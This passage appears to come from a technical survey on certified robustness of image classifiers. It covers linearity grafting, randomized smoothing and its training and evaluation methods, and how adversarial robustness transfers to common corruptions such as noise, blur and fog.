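A local bound can be tighter than a global one because many neurons cannot switch on or off within the perturbation set. The gain in certified accuracy was small on one small convolutional architecture, for which Menon and colleagues list 60.0% for GloRo and 60.7% for a network trained with local bounds.

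Linearity grafting tightens local bounds by replacing selected unstable ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, with trainable slope γ and offset ω. Linear functions need no relaxation, so they add no approximation error to the bound. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) choose neurons by their effect on the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its input interval by its largest absolute weight to the selected neurons in the next layer. They start with an adversarially trained network, graft the influential neurons working backwards through the layers, and then fine-tune with adversarial training.

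They state that grafting with a slope of at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. This is not true of the exact constant in every network. Two identical ReLUs with opposite output weights cancel, and grafting only one of them removes the cancellation, which can increase the constant. The claim is more likely to hold for computed bounds that add up absolute contributions, because these bounds ignore cancellation.

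In experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, grafting reduced the local Lipschitz constant to about the level of networks from certified training and improved certified accuracy without training on a certified loss. The method approaches the gap from the opposite side to BRONet, by starting with a network that already resists attacks and making it easier to verify.

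## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for the averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing works with any network, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz layers give guarantees only for networks built or trained to suit them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced its modern form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turned a classifier that is accurate under random noise into a second classifier whose prediction provably stays the same within some ℓ2 radius of the input. They certified predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certified defence could do at the time. However, the second classifier has to run the original network many times per image.

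### Voting and certifying

Call the network f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. To predict a label, they run f on n noisy copies of the image and count how often it returns each class. If the most frequent class is not significantly ahead of the second, the procedure abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when n was 100, 4% when n was 1,000 and 1% when n was 10,000.

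Certification needs more samples. A first batch of 100 noisy copies picks a candidate class A. A fresh batch of 100,000 then gives a lower confidence limit on p_A, the probability that f returns A. The simplest upper limit on p_B, the probability of the runner-up, is 1 minus that number. The label of g cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

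With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The ℓ∞ conversion used for Lipschitz networks turns this into 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255, on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. To cover 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the base network would have to return the same class on about 99.97% of noisy copies of an image.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit on p_A is slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95, or 4.4/255 in ℓ∞, and no base network can give a certified radius of 8/255 at that noise level.

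Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A makes the certified radius smaller than it needs to be when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this shortcut certifies nothing if p_A is one half or less, while the full formula can still give a positive radius. For example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2 give a radius of 0.18.

### Why the formula holds

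Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the image x by δ, so that the noisy copies centre on x + δ. We know only that f returns A for at least a share p_A of the noisy copies around x. The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes for A when the centre moves.

The copies that become most common after the move, relative to before, are those furthest in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore withholds A from exactly these copies. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Once the centre has moved towards this surface by ‖δ‖, the probability of A is

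Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. Every other base classifier gives A at least as many votes. The bound is tight because the worst classifier changes its label just beyond R. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about f.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a second proof that connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. They showed that a perturbation δ changes Φ⁻¹ of each class probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. When used as scores, these transformed probabilities have Lipschitz constant L = 1/σ, and the margin-based guarantee m/(2L) equals R. Averaging any network's predictions over noise thus gives a Lipschitz bound like the one orthogonal layers provide by construction.

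### What the certificate covers

*Position* (2025) notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length close to 27.7, so noisy copies almost never land near the original image. The base network could mislabel the clean image and everything within a distance of 10, and the vote would hardly change.

The certificate can also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 0.1% per image, so up to ten certificates could be false, on average, in a test set of 10,000 images.

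A real system may also abstain inside the certified radius. In the example with p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.6 lies inside that radius but could reduce the vote for the correct class to 53%. The ideal g would still be right, but 100 noisy copies are too few to distinguish 53% from a tie, so a real system using them would nearly always abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this. Since Salman and colleagues count abstentions as errors, accuracy under attack could fall below certified accuracy even if the proof is correct. In their tests, using more copies raised accuracy under attack.

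The noise level σ has to suit the data, because a larger σ scales up the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how the region that g assigns to a class can shrink and then vanish as σ grows. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then fell. At any noise level, the certified ball does not cover larger changes such as fog and frost.

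### Training the base classifier

Ordinary networks are poor base classifiers for smoothing because they are not trained on the noise it adds. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 10.9%, about the level of guessing, under noise with σ = 0.25.

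Cohen and colleagues trained with **noise augmentation**, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and leaves the rest of training unchanged. On ImageNet, this gave 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

**SmoothAdv**, from Salman and colleagues, adds an attack to training. For each training image, it searches for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, adds noise to the perturbed image and trains f on the result. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, this raised the best certified accuracy from 43% to 58% and reduced the share of images on which certification abstained from 15.2% to 3.3%. Attacking the base network instead, as in ordinary adversarial training, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than attacking the smoothed classifier.

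*MACER* (2020) introduced a training method of the same name that doesn't use attacks. The method estimates the certified radius of each training image and adds a loss term to increase that radius. MACER trains much faster than SmoothAdv, though one CIFAR-10 run still took 61.6 hours. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that such training increases the average certified radius by 10–20% but takes more than ten times as much computation.

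Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |

Both newer methods lose three to four points of clean accuracy and roughly double certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5. Their results are almost equal, so attacks during training do not seem essential for good certificates.

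### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the combination, so the classifier itself did not have to be trained to tolerate noise. The certificate applies to the smoothed combination, not to the original classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually turning noise into an image, and they learn this by predicting clean images from versions with many different amounts of noise. Each amount corresponds to a timestep t, at which the model expects the clean image scaled by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. To match smoothing noise of size σ, Carlini and colleagues choose t so that

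σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

multiply the noisy image by √α_t, run the denoiser once and classify the output. They needed no new training for their main ImageNet results:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise augmentation | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The advantage disappears at large radii, which require heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser then generates content from another class. Running the full generation process made this worse, because each step adds new random noise and the extra detail often did not match the original image. A deterministic sampler, which adds no noise, avoided the problem. At σ = 1.0, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35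 times per image.

Extra data explain part of the gain on ImageNet, but not all of the gain on CIFAR-10. A denoiser and a Wide-ResNet classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, with some fine-tuning on denoised images, reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Without synthetic images, LipNeXt reaches 43.3% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Smoothing requires much more computation at test time. LipNeXt needs one forward pass per certificate, while Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take about two minutes at the 825 images per second they reported with a larger classifier.

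### Attacks have to average over the noise

As with the random defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, the attacker has to average over many random draws. Salman and colleagues use m noisy copies. The order of the averaging and the logarithm matters. If F(x)_y is the probability that the base network gives to the correct class, the attack should maximise

−log( average over η of F(x′ + η)_y ),

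and not the average of −log F(x′ + η)_y. Consider a two-class problem with two noisy copies. One perturbation brings the correct class down to 0.4 on both copies, so both votes go wrong. Another leaves it at 0.9 on the first copy and reduces it to 0.01 on the second, so only one vote goes wrong. The first objective prefers the first perturbation, with a loss of 0.92 against 0.79. The average of the separate losses prefers the second, by 2.36 to 0.92, because one very confident mistake dominates it. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks of that kind and found them ineffective.

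The attack's strength also depends on the number of noisy copies, m. With m = 1, the attack was weaker than plain PGD on the base network. It became stronger as m grew, with no noticeable gain beyond m = 128. An evaluation that uses only a few noisy copies will therefore overstate a smoothed classifier's robustness.

### The gap between certificates and attacks

Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier beyond each image's certified radius R. A PGD-style attack succeeded on 17% of images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R. For about half of the images, the certificate therefore covers at least half the distance to an adversarial example. BRONet's certified radii were also typically about half the distance at which attacks succeeded. A stronger attack could only reduce the measured gap between the smoothing certificates and the nearest known adversarial examples.

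The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is moderate for noise-augmented CIFAR-10 networks. Salman and colleagues found that these networks' accuracy under attack was lower than SmoothAdv's certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 43% for noise augmentation and 58% for SmoothAdv, so the noise-augmented networks' accuracy under attack was less than 15 points above their certified accuracy. The comparison also implies that SmoothAdv has higher robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

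More recent evidence on the gap is thin. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* still calls it notable and attributes part of it to the smoothness of the base network, which the standard certificate ignores. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports differences of up to 30 points on network traffic data. That figure is weak evidence about images or about the certificate itself. The attacks were ℓ∞ perturbations made for another model, the certificates were for ℓ2, and only the attack figures excluded inputs the classifier already got wrong.

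### Smoothing against adversarial training

Later certified results for ℓ2 attacks contradict the general rule, stated by Nandy and colleagues, that smoothed classifiers are significantly less robust to attacks than adversarially trained networks. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned Wide-ResNet has 85.9% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues has similar clean accuracy and 61.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, so the smoothed classifier is almost certainly more robust. However, it is also a much larger system, and a larger adversarially trained network might be more robust than it is.

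Converting the ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ weakens it too much at the usual radius of 8/255, though it remains competitive at 2/255. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network of Salman and colleagues had 68.2% certified accuracy, above the 64.41% of MTL-IBP and about four points below the accuracy of PGD training under attack in CTBENCH. Some of their networks used extra images, so part of this result may come from the data. At the ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which just covers 8/255, they certified 24%, or 25% with extra data. At 8/255, interval-based training certifies about 35%, and PGD training reaches 36–40% under attack on CNN-7. The smoothed networks' accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks may be well above 25%, but the ℓ2 certificate can't establish this.

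Nandy and colleagues also tried to certify adversarially trained networks by smoothing them. Under noise with σ = 0.5, CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 16.1% after ℓ∞ adversarial training and 21.5% after ℓ2 adversarial training. Much of the failure came from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. These averages don't match those of noisy images. Recomputing them on noisy images raised accuracy to 62.4% and 64.9%, while an ordinary network reached only 22.0%. Adversarial training had therefore already taught the networks features that survive noise.

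With the new averages and σ fixed at 0.5, both adversarially trained networks had better certificates on CIFAR-10 than a network trained with noise augmentation, and the ℓ2 networks did about as well as SmoothAdv. Networks trained for too long, which makes them less robust to attacks, also had worse certificates. Nandy and colleagues take this as evidence that empirical and certified robustness are closely related. The results support a link among networks from the same training method, once the normalisation is corrected.

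Their stronger claim, that one classifier has both the original attack accuracy and the new certificate, does not hold, because they take the predicted label from the original network and the radius from the adapted, smoothed one. The smoothed classifier keeps its label after a perturbation inside that radius, but the original network's label may change.

Their highest scores use a procedure called Auto-Noise, which picks the σ that gives each image the largest estimated radius. The theorem assumes the same σ at every point in the ball, but Auto-Noise might pick a different σ for the perturbed image. Sun and colleagues warn that methods with a variable σ usually break the proof, though some later ones are sound.

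### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean of R over the test images, where R = 0 if the classifier is wrong or abstains. Sun and colleagues found ten smoothing papers from leading conferences that customised the base model and claimed the best results. Seven of them based that claim on ACR, although they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

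However, Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. With σ = 1, raising an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.3 to about 3.0. That adds as much to the average radius as correcting a misclassified image and raising its p_A to 0.76.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two classifiers on a two-class dataset with equally many images in each class. One is the constant classifier, which has p_A = 1 everywhere and is right on half of the images. The other classifier is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. With σ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.1%, their ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies:

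| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR, and its ACR grows without limit as the number of copies increases. With 100,000 copies it would be about 1.9, against just under 1.3 for the other classifier. Yet in every row of the table, the constant classifier has 50% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while the other has 100%.

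Training methods have shifted toward emphasizing easy images (p_A above 0.5), which raises ACR. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights during training. With noise augmentation, easy images had 0.45 times the effect of hard ones. With CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, they had 4.28 times the effect.

To test whether this shift could explain the progress in ACR, they changed noise augmentation to deliberately neglect hard images. Their version discards training images with low p_A, samples the easy ones more often and replaces random noise with adversarial noise of the same length. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest ACR of any method at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, its ACR was 0.760, compared with 0.684 for SmoothAdv and 0.562 for plain noise augmentation. However, its clean accuracy at that noise level was only 59.3%, more than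 nine points below plain noise augmentation. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the best earlier gain in ACR.

The higher scores reflect a real improvement at large radii. The same CIFAR-10 network certifies 29.0% of images at radius 1.5, three times as many as a network trained with noise augmentation. It does worse at small radii, however, and a single average does not show this tradeoff.

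Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same failure probability, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. If the number of copies varies, they should report the whole distribution of p_A, estimated with many copies. One classifier is then better than another only if, for every threshold p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images has p_A of at least p. In the two-class example, neither classifier passes this test, because the one with p_A = 0.9 is ahead at every threshold up to 0.9 (a radius of 1.28) and the constant classifier is ahead at higher thresholds.

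## Why robustness to small perturbations transfers unevenly to common corruptions

Raising every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the picture slightly brighter without changing its correct label. This change has size 25.5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. Its size in the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the usual radius of 0.5. Local robustness at either radius therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will give the brighter picture the same label.

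How a network handles a change outside the set depends on the change's direction as well as its length. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 also has a typical length of about 5.5. Yet Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that an adversarially trained network was much more accurate than an ordinary one on CIFAR-10-C's shot noise (82.8% against 59.3%) but less accurate on its brightness changes (87.1% against 94.0%).

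### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford and colleagues start from the error set, which contains every input that the network gets wrong. Accuracy under noise depends on how often noisy images land in this set. Adversarial robustness depends on how close the set comes to the clean image. For a linear classifier, either quantity determines the other. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the distance d to the flat boundary follows from the same formula as in the proof for randomized smoothing:

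d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the clean image, although the noisy images are about 5.5 from it. The noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so very little of it is in the direction of the decision boundary.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the linear formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its errors further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle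 error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

The formula also suggests why training inside a tiny ball can help against noise far outside it. If training moves a flat boundary from 0.05 to 0.1 away from an image, the noise level that causes 1% errors doubles from about 0.021 to 0.043. On a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length of that noise grows from 1.2 to 2.4, an increase much larger than the 0.05 the boundary moved.

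One part of the argument holds for any decision boundary. Suppose a network misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is then at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. So a network that makes many errors on noisy copies must have errors close to at least half of them.

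The theorem covers Gaussian noise, which has no preferred direction. Fog moves an image in only a few directions, and adversarial training can move the decision boundary closer to the image in those directions while moving it farther away in most others. Training could therefore make a classifier more robust to noise but less robust to fog.

The link between robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise is still useful for exposing bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

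### High and low frequencies

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Most of the content of natural photographs is at low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured which frequencies each corruption in CIFAR-10-C changes. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Many blurs remove fine detail, which is high-frequency. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies.

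They then added a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to test images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise made networks far more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. When noise with an ℓ2 norm of 8 was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

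To test whether reliance on low frequencies could cause the uneven transfer, Yin and colleagues trained another network without attacks or added noise, using a filter to remove high frequencies from its inputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
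| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filter alone reproduces the pattern, with gains on noise, blur and pixelation and losses on brightness, contrast and fog. This is good evidence that ignoring fine detail is enough to produce the pattern.

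Frequency explains only part of this unevenness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry little of a photograph's content, but cannot do the same with low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to obtain.

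A model can become more robust to noise without losing accuracy on fog and contrast. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, reached 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on contrast in the same comparison, and averaged 86.1% overall. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations so that training would not overlap with the test.

### Conflicting results on adversarial training

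Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found an overall gain on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found large losses on ImageNet-C and MNIST-C. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, then pointed out that earlier studies had used published networks without adjusting the training radius for corruptions. The table compares average corruption accuracy in the three studies. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

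| Study | Test set | Training radius | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 74.6% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100-C | ℓ2, tuned | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | not stated | 39.2% | 29.1% |
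| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 | not stated | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues | MNIST-C | not stated | 86.9% | 75.6% |

### How far radius, clean accuracy and corruption type explain the disagreement

Kireev and colleagues conclude that the adversarial training radius that gives the most robust network is not the best one for common corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, training at a radius of 8/255 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points compared with ordinary training, while training at 1/255 raised it by 8.1 points. The network trained at 1/255 had 93.3% clean accuracy, against 95.1% for the ordinary one. Kireev and colleagues chose radii using the test corruptions, which could inflate the result, but they report that choosing them on separate validation corruptions led to the same results.

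The perturbation radius cannot fully explain the uneven transfer. At a radius of 8/255, Ford and colleagues' network gained 4.6 points of accuracy on corrupted images, while Kireev and colleagues' lost 0.8. The first was a Wide-ResNet and the second a smaller ResNet-18, and their training settings also differed. On ImageNet-100-C, even the best radius improved accuracy by less than one point.

**Clean accuracy.** One way to allow for differences in clean accuracy is the relative loss that *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports alongside corruption accuracy:

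(clean accuracy − corruption accuracy) / clean accuracy.

Under common corruptions, the CIFAR-10 networks of Yin and colleagues lose 19.7% of their clean accuracy with ordinary training and 7.2% with adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks lose nearly equal shares, 47.9% with ordinary training and 51.9% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is about ten points less accurate on corrupted images, but its clean accuracy is also lower, at 60.5% compared with 75.2%. If it had lost the same share as the ordinary network, its accuracy on corrupted images would have been about 31.5%, so its lower clean accuracy accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap.

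Fog and contrast, two of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, account for about half of the average accuracy loss in both models. Accuracy on fog fell from 45.8% to 5.8% for the ResNet-50 and from 49.1% to 4.6% for the ResNet-152. Accuracy on contrast fell from 39.1% to 7.8% for the ResNet-50 and from 42.8% to 9.3% for the ResNet-152. The share due to these two corruptions overlaps with the effect of lower clean accuracy, which also reduces accuracy on fog. The ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images rose by 8.6 points. But its accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 29.3% to 20.5%, which the frequency account does not predict.

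The MNIST-C results fit the frequency account even less well. Adversarial training raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 63%, but lowered it from 96% to 55% on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, and from 88% to 27% on brightness changes.

Ford and colleagues offer a different explanation for MNIST. A network can resist small ℓ∞ perturbations of the digits by rounding each pixel to black or white, and they report that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues seems to do this. Rounding erases any change too small to cross the threshold but preserves an impulse that turns a black pixel white. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would also push about 5% of fully black or white pixels across a threshold of 0.5. At that noise level, they measured an accuracy of 96.9% for an ordinary network and 78.2% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained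 network met the formal definition in a way that depended on the ℓ∞ limit on each pixel's change, so its robustness did not carry over to this noise.

The choice of summary metric can also change which network appears more robust. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one by 3.7 points on average corruption accuracy but does worse on mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. It scores 108, where lower is better and the ordinary network scores 100 by definition. The ordinary network misclassifies only 10.0% of foggy images, so the adversarially trained network's 27.4% counts as a ratio of 2.7. Adversarial training halves the large error under shot noise, but that offsets little of the increase from fog.

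The file format also affects measured robustness. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, which adds compression on top of each corruption. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on Gaussian noise. In fog, the noise-trained network was 6.0 points worse on freshly corrupted images but only 0.1 points worse on the published files.

### Training aimed at corruptions

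Adversarial training is rarely the best way to improve accuracy on corrupted images. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100-C, it reached 48.4% accuracy, while training with Gaussian noise added to half of the images reached 55.2%. That comparison is not quite fair, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. AugMix, which blends several chains of image transformations and avoids the test corruptions, reached 59.3% with a consistency term added to the loss.

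Corruption accuracy also depends on how many of the training images are noisy. Kireev and colleagues measured 80.5% on CIFAR-10 when they added Gaussian noise to every training image, and 85.0% when they added it to only half. The network trained entirely on noisy images had its lowest loss near the noise level used in training, and a higher loss on cleaner images. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors of a given σ have about the same length, so this training controls the average loss on a thin shell around each image. Adversarial training aims to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, including near the centre, and it did not overfit to one noise level.

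Kireev and colleagues also changed the perturbation set. Their method perturbs the outputs of several layers inside the network to approximate, with little compute, a distance that tracks how similar two pictures look. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.4% with ℓ2 adversarial training to 84.1%, and raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-C to 48.8%. With AugMix and the consistency term added, it reached 89.6% and 61.1%, respectively. The small gain from the new distance suggests that a better-shaped perturbation set helps, though much less than varied training images.

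Robustness to common corruptions also transfers weakly to small perturbations. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noise that a second network had learned to make as harmful as possible. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 51.1%, and accuracy on its non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.7%. Against an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of only 0.001, the network's accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary training and 58.5% for adversarial training.

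Training on one corruption also does not reliably help with another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), where "adversarial" refers to training on corrupted images, found that fine-tuning on blur or noise improved accuracy on the same kind of corruption but neither helped nor harmed accuracy on other kinds.

### Newer adversarial training methods

Recent methods have higher accuracy under attack, but corruption accuracy does not always rise with it. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with seven adversarial methods, each with four kinds of data augmentation. With Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, the seven methods rank in the same order by corruption accuracy as by clean accuracy. The rank correlation between corruption accuracy and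 accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.21.

Two of the methods show the difference. IKL-AT, a refinement of TRADES-style training, scored 55.85% under AutoAttack and 74.28% on corruptions. TRADES-EMFF had the lowest AutoAttack score of the seven methods, 51.81%, but the second-highest corruption score, 78.09%. Clean accuracy was 82.67% for IKL-AT and 87.04% for TRADES-EMFF.

With AugMix, the six existing methods' corruption accuracy again follows their clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.83) and not their accuracy under attack (−0.54). With basic augmentation, the six are within 0.8 points of each other in both clean and corruption accuracy, too close for their order to mean much. Sournac and colleagues' own method, EV-AT, has the highest clean accuracy (88.16%) and corruption accuracy (79.91%) in that setting, and the third-highest accuracy under attack.

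Augmentation can affect corruption accuracy more than the choice of adversarial training method does. Replacing basic augmentation with AutoAugment raised TRADES-EMFF's corruption accuracy from 75.97% to 81.37%, while its accuracy under attack rose by less than a percentage point. All the networks compared were adversarially trained at a radius of 8/255. Without a network trained without adversarial examples as a baseline, we cannot tell whether adversarial training at that radius helps on balance.

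### Probabilistic robustness

Local robustness fails if a single perturbation in the set changes the label, however rare that perturbation is. Probabilistic robustness measures how often random perturbations leave the label correct:

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) gives the correct label ),

where δ comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise of at most γ per pixel value. A correctly classified image that is locally robust over the whole set has a PR of 1, but an image with a PR very close to 1 can still have adversarial examples. Suppose a flat boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value has a typical length of nearly 1, ten times that distance, yet fewer than one random draw in ten million would cross the boundary.

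*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on probabilistic robustness (PR), using 229 networks and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually gave higher PR than methods designed to improve it. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack but a PR of 97.6% under uniform noise of up to 0.03. A PGD-trained network had 46.3% accuracy and a PR of 99.6%. The gap in PR widens with stronger noise and is large at 0.12, about four times the training radius.

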